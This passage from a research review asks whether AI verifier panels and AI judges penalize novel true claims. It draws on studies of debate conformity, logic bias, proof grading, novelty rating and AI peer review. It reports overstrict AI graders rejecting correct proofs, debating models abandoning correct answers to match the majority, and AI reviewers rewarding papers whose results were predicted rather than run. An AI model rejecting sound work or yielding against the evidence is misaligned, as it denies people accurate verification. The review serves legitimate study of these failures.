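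In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often a lone dissenter joins the majority in an ordinary debate among three copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, with different personas. Correct dissenters switched to the majority's wrong answer in 22.5% of cases on school science questions, 41.7% on questions about popular misconceptions, 43.3% on school mathematics and 51.4% on harder mathematics. Wrong dissenters switched to the majority's correct answer in 65% to 79% of cases. Wu and colleagues also trained a controller to choose which answers each model sees, which cut the rate of switches from correct to wrong answers to between 12.5% and 18.3%. They did not measure how often the models would have changed their answers anyway, so some of these switches may be due to instability rather than conformity.

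Wrong minorities give way more often than correct ones, so a dissenter that holds out deserves more attention. At the rates for harder mathematics, 49% of correct lone dissenters and 26% of wrong ones do not join the majority in the next round. If a quarter of lone dissenters are right at the start, about 38% of those that remain are right. That is still too few to justify overturning the vote, but it could be enough for an external check, especially if missing a discovery would be a serious loss.

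Discussion can also remove the disagreement that would have prompted such a check. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of them, and on 469 of those (23.9%) they all ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. The share was lowest in mathematics (12.1%) and highest in law (34.8%). In some of these disputes all the models may have been wrong from the start, so 469 is an upper limit on how many times the group abandoned a correct answer. By the last round, 586 of the 4,020 unanimous answers were wrong, and 80% of those had begun as disagreements that the final answers don't show.

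A model can be less likely to abandon a correct answer when one other participant also gives it. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models and found that they switched to a wrong answer more often with each additional participant who gave it. When one of the other participants gave the correct answer, the rate fell by 7.5 points on a general knowledge test and by 16 points on short factual questions. The effect came from what the dissenter said, not from the loss of unanimity.

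*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams underperformed by 6.3% to 41.1% even when told which member was the expert, because they sought a compromise instead of relying on that member. The problem grew with team size. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested conformed readily when the group's answer was close to the model's own, but hardly at all when it was far away. A lone expert may therefore find it especially hard to move a panel toward an unexpected conclusion.

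### A minority answer is not a novel claim

In all these experiments, a minority answer is one that few models on the panel give, whereas a claim's novelty depends on its relation to the literature. If only one model solves a routine arithmetic problem, its answer is in the minority but not novel. A whole panel could also accept a novel claim, such as the Jacobian counterexample, if every verifier did the algebra.

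A lone dissenting model can be right without its answer being unexpected. In He and colleagues' study, the lone model was right most often on CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday knowledge, in 47% of splits. TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, came closest to testing unexpected truths, and the lone model was right in 27.6% of its splits, close to the overall average of 25.5%. But even those answers contradict only popular belief. Experts already knew them, and the models could have learned them from the same literature.

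To test the effect of novelty with such an experiment, researchers would need a set of novel and conventional claims that an external check has shown to be true. Both groups would need to be equally hard to check, since models defer to other models more often on hard tasks. Researchers would also have to classify the claims by comparing them with the literature available when the models were trained, not by how the models vote. If "novel" meant that most verifiers reject the claim, a majority vote would reject every novel truth by definition.

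The set would also need false novel claims, to show whether acceptance by only one verifier is better evidence of truth for novel claims than for conventional ones. Each verifier would give a first verdict alone, a second after reconsidering alone, and a third after the discussion. If correct minorities abandoned their verdicts after discussion on 60% of novel truths but only 40% of equally difficult conventional ones, discussion would be putting novel truths at a disadvantage. If the rates were equal, the panel could still reject more novel truths, because fewer verifiers might have accepted them initially.

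## Tests of AI verifiers on unexpected claims known to be true

Some experiments come close to such a test, because the researchers knew the right verdicts without asking the verifiers. They took those verdicts from the rules of logic, from mathematicians who read proofs step by step, or from news reports of events after a model's training data ended.

### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

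An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. For example, if all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, and at least one canine exists, then some dogs are cats. The conclusion is absurd, but the argument is valid, so a verifier asked only whether the conclusion follows should accept it.

Psychologists have long known that people tend to call an argument valid when they believe its conclusion. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested whether language models do the same. They built 1,280 arguments with two premises each, covering all 64 pairs of premises in classical logic. They filled in each pair with ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half of the arguments had conclusions that are true in the real world, and the rest had false ones. About 42% of the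 arguments were valid.

Ten open-weight models judged 384 of these arguments, first answering immediately and then reasoning step by step before answering. The table shows how often they rejected valid arguments. The gap is the rejection rate for unbelievable conclusions minus the rate for believable ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Believable, rejected | Unbelievable, rejected | Gap | Gap after reasoning |
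|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 71% | 71 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 68% | 60 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 39% | 39 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 36% | 29 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 30% | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3% | 39% | 36 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 10% | 6 | 11 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0% | 28% | 28 | 14 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0% | 16% | 16 | −1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1% | 25% | 24 | 1 |

The average gap is 34 points for immediate answers and 6 points after reasoning. Only Qwen3-32B's gap grew when it reasoned. Differences of a point or two mean little because they reflect only one or two arguments.

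This experiment comes close to measuring a single verifier's novelty penalty. It varies how unexpected the conclusion is while keeping difficulty nearly constant, because both groups use the same logical forms and vocabulary. But the unexpected conclusions are false rather than new. A model has overwhelming evidence that dogs are not cats, while a novel true claim may contradict only a conjecture. The gap for immediate answers could therefore overstate the penalty on real discoveries. The gap after reasoning could understate it, because these arguments take only a step or two to check and a research proof may take hundreds. The models are also smaller and older than today's leading systems.

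The same bias prevents some false acceptances. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it accepted 32.5% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 2% of those with unbelievable ones. A believable conclusion can also hide a gap in a proof. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model's proof left out a rule that one step needed. A formal checker rejected the step, but the AI judges accepted it, apparently because they filled in the missing rule themselves.

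Bertolazzi and colleagues tested models one at a time, but the earlier voting formula can be used to estimate how a panel would perform. If three verifiers made independent mistakes at Qwen2.5-14B's rates and answered immediately, a majority vote would widen the gap from 60 points to 74, because each verifier would reject most valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. If they reasoned first, the vote would narrow the gap from 5.6 points to 1.3. Real verifiers share errors, so both changes would probably be smaller.

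### Changing how the models represent validity

The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations for arguments the model classified as valid and subtracted the average for those it classified as invalid. The result is a direction that represents "valid". They found a direction for "plausible" in the same way, using single statements that the model classified as true or false.

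The directions for plausibility and validity were similar. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, their similarity was roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in the two models that the paper examines most closely. The direction for "harmless", used as a comparison, had almost no similarity to the one for validity. Pushing a model's activations along the plausibility direction also changed its verdicts on validity, so plausibility can cause a verdict of "valid". In nine of the ten models, doing this at the most sensitive layer reversed more than three quarters of the verdicts.

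Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to separate validity from plausibility. They subtracted the model's average activations during the plausibility task from its average activations during the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference to its activations while it judged arguments. The "content effect", which is the average of the gap on valid arguments and the gap on invalid ones, fell from 34.8 points to 7.2 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21.3 to 4.3 in Qwen3-14B. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement because the researchers chose which layer to modify by looking at the results.

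Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy barely changed (81.6% before the correction and 82.2% after), so the correction mostly spread its errors more evenly instead of removing them. For Qwen3-14B, the paper reports a rise from 86.5% to 96.7%, but it also gives 96.7% for the same model reasoning without the correction, so one of the two 96.7% figures may be a copying error.

The two directions remained just as similar when the models reasoned, so reasoning reduced the bias in a different way. The researchers suspect that models confuse the concepts because valid arguments in their training text usually have true premises, but they did not test this.

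### How often graders reject correct proofs

Proof grading is closer to what research panels do. For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 AI-written proofs for problems from university courses, textbooks, contests and doctoral exams. Mathematicians with PhD-level training marked the errors in each proof, and AI graders then judged the same proofs without a reference solution. The table shows results for six of the graders. The last column covers only correct proofs from a set of 31 doctoral-level problems.

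| Grader | Correct proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct doctoral-level proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 35% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22% | 29% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21% | 27% | 47% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18% | 33% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 62% | 4% |

Every grader in the study accepted flawed proofs at a higher rate than it rejected correct ones, and the difference was very large for the lenient graders. The false-acceptance rates may overstate the danger, though, because the benchmark counts a proof as flawed even if its only errors are small and easy to fix.

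Kong and colleagues sorted two graders' false rejections into two types. The first is excess strictness, where the grader rejects a proof for skipping a routine step or for a harmless flaw in presentation. In one case, a grader rejected a valid argument about stability because it used a standard approximation without deriving it. The second is mismatched interpretation, where the grader rejects a proof because it uses a different but equivalent definition. For example, the Borel sets can be defined using either open or closed intervals, and a grader that used the open-interval definition rejected a proof that used closed intervals.

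Excess strictness accounted for 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 false rejections and 12 of the 17 by a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B. The smaller model's other five came from mismatched interpretations. Mismatched interpretations seem more likely than excess strictness to affect novel work, which often introduces its own definitions. But a strict grader might also require more detail for an unexpected result. All the study's problems have known answers, so it can't show whether this happens.

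The doctoral-level results show why a test has to hold difficulty fixed. GPT-5.5 rejected 47% of correct proofs there, compared with 21% overall, although none of the theorems was new. If a study compared hard novel results with easier conventional ones, it could find a gap of 26 points that had nothing to do with novelty. (The doctoral set contains only 91 proofs, correct and flawed together, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

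Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier, and its false-rejection rate depended heavily on its training examples. At one stage it rejected 34% of correct proofs. The rate rose to 43% after they added difficult, mostly flawed examples, and dropped to 19% when they added about 1,200 correct proofs made by repairing flawed ones. Training a verifier on surprising claims that are mostly false could similarly make it more likely to reject surprising claims, but the study didn't test this.

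The finished system runs this verifier eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs accept it. This rule lowered the acceptance of correct proofs from 81% to 79% and of flawed proofs from 23% to 15%. If the runs had been independent, the acceptance of correct proofs would have fallen to about 19%, but runs of one model mostly agree about which proofs are correct. However, this test used only 94 proofs, and the verifier had a reference solution, which a new result would lack.

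A missing reference may matter more than the small gains in *Scaling Generative Verifiers* suggested. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) compared AI scores with expert scores for 435 solutions to competition problems, on a scale from 0 to 7. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, OpenAI's o3 scored good proofs 0.8 points lower on average than it did with them, even though its scores were too generous overall. It also overrated poor proofs by 1.7 points, so it was worse at telling good proofs from bad ones.

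Taking the median of five o3 runs reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.98 points for one run to 0.93. The best version of this grader overrated and underrated proofs about equally often. It underrated some because it applied too strict a standard for detail or counted one flaw twice.

### Unusual methods

None of these studies reports false-rejection rates separately for standard and unusual methods of proof, but several contain hints. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that small AI judges occasionally rejected correct competition solutions that used uncommon notation or non-standard derivations, but it doesn't give a rate. Among its three best judges, 60 to 65% of errors were false acceptances. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) describes a judge that was mostly accurate but too strict. It rejected one valid proof for using a theorem the problem had not mentioned.

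Grading instructions can also make a verifier penalize unexpected methods. Ma and colleagues told o3 either to give credit for valid alternative approaches or to follow the marking scheme literally. Its average score matched the experts' under the flexible instructions and was 0.3 points too low under the literal ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which tended to be too generous, became more accurate under the literal instructions. Tightening the instructions to correct a lenient verifier may therefore also make it less likely to accept an unfamiliar approach.

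Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, made a similar comparison with more than 1,300 AI-written proofs for 272 university-level problems. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark, and gave full credit for any valid method. Seven AI judges graded the proofs under a general rubric and under one that penalized proofs for using theorems beyond the course. Of the proofs the experts had passed, DeepSeek-V3 failed 12.3% under the general rubric and 16.1% under the other. The increase is partly due to the judge following its rubric, since the experts had not applied the penalty.

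DeepSeek-V3, the harshest of the seven judges, passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's false rejections to proofs that depart from standard templates, but they did not test this by sorting the proofs by method. They acknowledge that their experts may have undervalued some valid non-standard proofs. Any such proof would count as flawed in their data, so a judge that accepted it would appear to have made a mistake.

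Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) sorted proofs by method in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*. They had a language model summarize the technique in each correct solution and group similar solutions together. But a language model also decided which solutions were complete enough to include, so any unusual proof it wrongly rejected was never grouped.

### Refuting what the problem says

While grading, the experts discovered that a few QEDBench problems have false statements. One concerns the minimum spanning tree of a network, the set of links that connects every point with the least total weight. The task is to prove that this tree is unique if and only if two properties hold, but one direction of that claim is false. A solver gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 accepted the counterexample as valid but gave the solution only 0.75, below the pass mark, because the task was to write a proof.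 Gemini 3.0 Pro also took off marks for this, giving 0.9, although it described the solver's insight as superior to the problem statement.

These judges recognized that the unexpected refutation was correct but gave it a low score because it didn't do what the problem asked. A panel that received only the score couldn't tell whether the judges had found the refutation wrong.

The example is also less clear than Gonzalez and colleagues suggest. DeepSeek-V3's review praised the solution for showing that the second property alone is equivalent to having a unique tree. One of the paper's experts said this is also false, and gave GPT-5 Pro only 0.25 on this problem for claiming it. If DeepSeek-V3 and the expert graded the same solution, DeepSeek-V3 took marks off for the correct part and missed the actual error, and its score was too high rather than too low.

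The opposite mistake may be more common. Another problem asked for a proof of a false algebraic statement, and some solvers invented properties to prove it. The experts gave these proofs 0 or 0.25, but nearly all of the leading AI judges gave 0.9. In both cases the judges' scores agreed with the problem statement. If a prompt presented the Jacobian map as an attempt to prove the conjecture, a verifier with this tendency might mark it down even after checking the algebra.

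These are individual cases, and the judges graded separately. In a proper comparison, the same judges would grade equally difficult refutations and confirmations only on whether each one is correct.

### Events after the training data ends

Claims about recent events are new to a model in a different way, since its training data can't have covered them. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested GPT-4o-mini on events after October 2023, when its training data ended. They collected 40 true claims from news outlets and official sources, and had GPT-4o write 240 false claims about the same events. While role-playing 50 different American adults, GPT-4o-mini rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7, without any supporting evidence.

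The model gave the true claims an average rating of 4.03, almost exactly the middle of the scale, and the false claims 3.25. It rated a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one about 68% of the time. It was weakest on false claims about which it reported having no factual knowledge, rating true claims only 0.28 points higher than those.

On average, GPT-4o-mini neither believed nor disbelieved the true claims, which is reasonable for a model that has no evidence. The ratings can't show a false-rejection rate because the model never had to accept or reject a claim. They also can't show a novelty penalty because the experiment had no comparable claims from before the cutoff. The claims were new but not necessarily unexpected, and the 50 simulated adults were all the same model, so they weren't a panel of different verifiers.

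The experiment did show that instructions can lower a model's ratings of true claims. Guo and colleagues told the models about common persuasion strategies in misinformation, such as appeals to fear. This helped GPT-4o-mini tell true claims from false ones. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the same information, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall. The problem disappeared when the researchers added a reminder that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. Verifiers told to look for warning signs might need a similar reminder that a surprising claim isn't necessarily false.

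Other evidence on recent facts is mixed. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that five models performed at chance on events after their training, but the results don't separate true claims from false ones. Models can do much better when they can read the relevant documents. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether AI judges notice when an answer relies on an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. Claude, Gemini and Gemma each judged 48 correct answers that cited the newer standard, with the text of both standards provided. None objected that the newer standard was not the valid one. The test did not require the newer standard to postdate the judges' training, so it shows only that judges can accept an updated source when they have its text.

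Claude and Gemma each raised other objections to 19 of these 48 correct answers, and Gemini did so for 22. If a panel counted every objection as a vote to reject, Claude and Gemma would each vote to reject about 40% of the correct answers and Gemini about 46%, even though none of them doubted the newer standard.

### The penalty for a single verifier

Of these experiments, only the one on logic measured something like a novelty penalty. The penalty was large when models answered immediately and usually small when they reasoned first, which fits the earlier suggestion that a verifier relies on its expectations when it doesn't complete the check. A current model that can work through a short counterexample, such as the Jacobian map, may therefore show little or no penalty when judging it.

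There is no comparable measurement for long proofs, and the graders' overall rejection rates don't show how often they reject novel ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 4% of correct proofs, but it could have rejected every novel one if fewer than 4% of the correct proofs were novel. Strict graders such as GPT-5.5 reject many correct proofs of familiar theorems, so when they reject a novel proof, that isn't in itself a sign of bias against novelty.

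## How AI judges rate novel research ideas and papers

Many AI judges rate research for its originality or overall merit instead of deciding whether a claim is correct. Developers use them to sort AI-generated ideas, and conferences have begun to use them to review papers. Most of these judges score generously, especially when rating the novelty of text by other models. If AI models were simply averse to novelty, they would give unfamiliar work low marks.

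### Hypotheses judged by scientists and by models

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. The study contacted the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each preprint, language models received the puzzle it addressed and some background, then proposed their own hypotheses. The scientists rated five of these from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. In total, 5,259 scientists provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

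Three AI judges rated the hypotheses on the same scale: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. None correlated above 0.35 with the scientists on any rating. The scientists scored weak hypotheses harshly, while the judges placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. The judges did best at rating the probability that a hypothesis was true, which is the rating closest to a verifier's task.

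The judges also rated the hypotheses in the authors' own papers, and found them less novel than the AI-written ones. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI-written hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the authors' hypotheses 6.20. Gemini's averages were 6.67 and 4.36. Bao and colleagues warn that assessments of AI-generated science could become too optimistic if AI judges replace experts. The warning is reasonable, but the scientists rated only the AI-written hypotheses, so these figures can't show how far the judges were wrong.

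In a statistical model of the scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis, its rated probability of being true had more weight (0.31) than its novelty (0.12). The scientists also gave higher probabilities to hypotheses that resembled their own. They may have been right to do so, since many had already tested their ideas, but grant reviewers' treatment of highly novel proposals suggests that experts can also be too cautious.

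One way to correct AI judges is to train them on expert ratings. Bao and colleagues trained a small model to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. In biology, its predictions were correct 69% of the time for novelty and 67% for probability, whereas reviewers at 46 conferences agreed on the better of two papers only 61% of the time. But if experts overestimate the probability of familiar hypotheses, a model trained this way will learn to do the same, and comparing its ratings with theirs won't reveal the error.

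The models rarely made one kind of unexpected claim, that an effect others might expect would be absent. Researchers had made such a prediction in 0.8% of the papers, and every model did so less often. For 90.6% of those papers, no model made one. This gap suggests that the models lean toward treating effects as real, though they might still accept a claim that an effect is absent when someone else supplies the evidence.

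### Research questions that look new

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by humans and by AI. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions reconstructed from 746 computer science papers. Language models read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five new ones. In 50 cases, two experts and two AI judges decided whether the paper's question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious. The experts did not know which question came from the paper.

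| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Both experts preferred the authors' work, even though GPT-5.5's entry was the best of five attempts, judged against a single question. The two experts' verdicts matched in only 60% of cases, so non-obviousness is partly a matter of taste. The AI judges' verdicts matched the experts' even less often, in 22% to 40% of cases.

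According to the experts, many of the AI-written questions were phrased as gaps in the literature but were narrow and close to the papers the model had read. The judges may have rewarded the phrasing. A comparison of the texts supports the distinction between new wording and new content. Software that scores similarity in meaning rated the authors' questions as slightly closer to the earlier papers than GPT-5.5's questions, although the experts found the authors' questions less obvious. Bao and colleagues likewise found that automatic measures of novelty, such as how rare a text's word sequences are, predicted scientists' novelty ratings little better than chance.

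### Novelty verdicts that depend on the prompt

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, October 2026) tested how stable AI judgments of novelty are. The researchers chose highly rated papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Most reviewers of each paper had praised it as original, and none had called it unoriginal. The researchers paired each paper's abstract with either an abstract whose originality reviewers had disputed or an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in a single attempt. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic then had to pick the more novel of the two.

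One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked only which idea was novel, without mentioning reviewers. Leaving out the reviewers changed GPT-5.4's verdict in 55.8% of cases on the pairs with an AI-written idea and cut its accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%. It affected Claude Opus 4.6 less than GPT-5.4 on these pairs, but more on pairs written entirely by people.

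The accuracy figures depend on the assumption that the AI-written ideas were less novel. A computer science professor who compared 30 pairs without knowing their source judged the AI-written idea less novel every time. The instability doesn't depend on that assumption, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

Each of these verdicts came from a kind of panel, made up of six calls to the same model, three for each order of presentation. Changing one sentence in the prompt still changed the panel's verdict. When the judges rated ideas one at a time, Sternlicht and colleagues found that replacing a majority vote of three calls with a single call changed the judges' scores by less than five points on a 100-point scale, sometimes raising them. Voting cancels random variation between runs but not the influence of a prompt that all the runs share.

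Giving the judges related papers to read did not reliably help. The researchers examined ten cases in which a judge switched from a correct verdict to a wrong one after reading five abstracts of earlier work. In one case, the judge had agreed with human reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel. After reading an abstract on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a simple combination of the two. In another, the judge had recognized an idea as a routine combination, but then decided it was novel because none of the abstracts contained it.

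The second mistake is easy to make because a search can't prove that something is new. *PRISM* (2026) explains that a reviewer's claim that a paper is novel gains support whenever a search finds no close match, while a claim that it is *not* novel needs a specific earlier paper. Reviewing systems also differ in how often they call work novel. In PRISM's tests, SEA judged the contribution novel in 83% of its statements about novelty and DeepReview in 41%, compared with 62% for human reviewers.

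A more structured method can do better. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts a paper's claims, collects related work and compares the two step by step. It reached the same conclusion about novelty as human reviewers on 75.3% of 182 ICLR submissions. But more elaborate systems don't always do better. Sternlicht and colleagues built a judge on a newer model with unlimited web searches, and it scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with an ordinary prompt and cost ten times as much.

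Generous judges can also fail to recognize the most novel work. For *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) collected 1,381 ideas from earlier ICLR submissions, with human novelty scores converted to a scale from 1 to 5. Their test set had 34 ideas with a score of 5, and GPT-5 and o3 gave none of them a 5. No model correctly gave a 1 to any of the 15 ideas with that score. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, so they overrated the least novel ideas and underrated the most novel ones. Averaging such scores across a panel would do little to distinguish an exceptional idea, even if every member rated it favorably.

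### Scores for whole papers

AI reviewers are often lenient about papers too. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) reports that language models gave average scores of 7.5 to 9.0, while human reviewers' median scores were 3 to 7. But the leniency varies by model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from two conferences. On papers from ICLR 2025, Llama-3.3-70B scored 1.81 points above the human reviewers on average, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.54 points below them. A panel's leniency can therefore depend on which models are on it, as it did at Agents4Science.

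*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a whole conference. Three AI reviewers scored each paper, read a reply from a simulated author and could revise their scores. A simulated area chair then added a rating, and papers averaging at least 6 passed. The main simulation used GPT-5.5 for every role, and the researchers checked the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Among papers that human reviewers had scored equally, AI judges gave lower scores to those that mainly exposed failures or risks, such as audits of bias or studies of how to defeat a model's safeguards, than to those that proposed a new method. The gap was 0.475 points with GPT-5.5 and with Gemini, and 0.313 points with DeepSeek. Papers on failures or risks that started with low scores did not recover after five rounds of revision. Under GPT-5.5, their average fell from 5.00 to 4.75.

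This result may mean that AI judges underrate some novel true claims, because a counterexample or a failed replication is also bad news for an accepted idea. The researchers suspect that training models to give positive responses makes them mark such papers down. But a paper can be critical without being unexpected. Few specialists would be surprised that someone had defeated a model's safeguards, so the result is better evidence of a penalty on criticism than on novelty.

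The same simulation shows that a merit score can be a poor test of truth. To save money, the system that wrote the AI papers did not run their experiments, but predicted the results and wrote them up. The AI reviewers still gave these papers between 0.14 and 0.33 points more than human papers on the same topics, and the panels passed 56% to 71% of them, compared with 47% to 49% of the human papers.

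A human reviewer who saw only the text might also have missed this. In the 15 pairs where the AI reviewers had most favored the AI-written paper, trained annotators preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of their judgments and the AI-written one in 33.3%. The annotators might have disagreed less with the AI reviewers on the other pairs, where the AI reviewers favored the AI-written paper less strongly or not at all.

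### How much AI reviewers overlap

A panel of reviewers is useful partly because its members notice different things. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers paired criticisms from different reviews of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21.0% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with 3.1% of pairs from two human reviewers.

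The sevenfold difference is partly due to the length of the reviews. Human reviews averaged 8.8 points and AI reviews 4.2, because the researchers had limited the models to five. When reviews contain more points, a randomly chosen pair of points is less likely to match. Multiplying each rate by the length of a review gives a fairer comparison. A point from one AI reviewer had roughly 0.9 matches in another AI review, and a point from a human had roughly 0.3 in another human review. By that estimate, AI reviewers repeated each other about three times as much as people did. The limit of five may also have pushed all three models toward the most prominent problems.

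Overlap is harmless when the shared points are correct, and most of them probably were. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' points correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Of the AI reviewers' points, 26% were ones that no human had raised, and 82% of those were correct.

The most common complaint was that AI reviewers did not know a field's customs. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis. An expert replied that the collaboration at CERN keeps that material internally and that authors are not expected to release it. Such mistakes affect work that is conventional within its specialty. If they led to rejections, they would raise the false-rejection rate for conventional true claims and so reduce the novelty penalty.

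AI reviewers' overall scores are also correlated. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had reviewers based on GPT and Claude score 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Good reviewers should agree to some extent because they prefer better papers, but if quality as people see it were the main cause of the agreement, the AI scores should also have followed the human scores more closely. A panel of such reviewers therefore provides fewer independent opinions than it has members.

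The AI reviewers seem to share, among other things, a preference for certain writing styles. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers, guided by an earlier AI review, to raise their scores without improving the science. The scores rose by 0.45 points on average. In *LLM-REVal*, the average score of human papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after a model polished 40% of the text while preserving the reported results. That increase is about half the larger gap between critical papers and their matched controls, so changes in style alone could decide some cases near the pass mark.

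### AI reviews at real conferences

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, where all 22,977 main-track submissions received an AI review alongside the human ones. The organizers describe the trial in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). In a survey that Baumann and colleagues summarize, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points nobody had considered. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasize minor problems.

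Such fault-finding resembles the excessive strictness that led GPT-5.5 to reject correct proofs. At AAAI-26, human reviewers read the same papers and could disregard a trivial objection. A panel of only AI verifiers has no human to do this, and its members may all raise the same objection. The survey recorded people's opinions of the reviews, so it can't show whether the AI reviewers were wrong more often about surprising results.

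Conferences have also tried giving AI a smaller role. At ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on the human reviews rather than on the papers, so people still judged the novel claims. Of the reviewers who received its comments, 27% revised their reviews. The following year, ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models, and Baumann and colleagues report that a detection tool classified 21% of that year's 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. A paper with several such reviews would have been judged by something close to an AI panel without its author knowing.

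### Why generous judges may still reject novel truths

Originality and truth are separate judgments, and what raises a claim's rating on one may even lower its rating on the other. A claim that contradicts the literature is likely to earn a high novelty score, but the same contradiction makes a model doubt it before checking the evidence. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that training on published work gives a model each field's consensus as its starting point. In the imagined panel, the model that did no algebra could have given the Jacobian map 9 out of 9 for novelty while voting to reject it.

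AI judges that reject few papers overall can still penalize novelty heavily. And if a conference accepts a fixed share of papers, scoring every paper generously raises the score needed for acceptance without improving authors' chances.

A small bias can matter more when a panel's scores are close together. Suppose a panel deducts half a point for unexpected results, and the papers with those results would otherwise average exactly the pass mark, so half of them would pass. If their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the deduction lowers the share that pass from 50% to 37%. If the standard deviation is only 0.5 points, as it might be for judges that avoid extreme scores, the share falls to 16%. The half-point deduction is hypothetical, but it is close to the 0.475 points that critical papers lost in *LLM-REVal*.

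If an AI judge mistakes unfamiliar wording for new content, studies that rely on it could also underestimate the novelty penalty. For example, a panel might reject novel true claims 20 percentage points more often than conventional ones. If a study uses the judge to sort true claims into these two groups, and half of the "novel" group are conventional claims in unusual language, the study will find a gap of only 10 points, assuming the panel treats those claims like any other conventional claim.

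## How to measure the penalty

To measure the novelty penalty, researchers would give a panel true and false claims, some novel and some conventional, and count its mistakes on each kind. They need an external check to establish which claims are true, and someone other than the verifiers to decide which are novel. They also need to store each verifier's verdict before combining them, or they can't tell how much of the penalty comes from combining the verdicts and how much from the individual verifiers.

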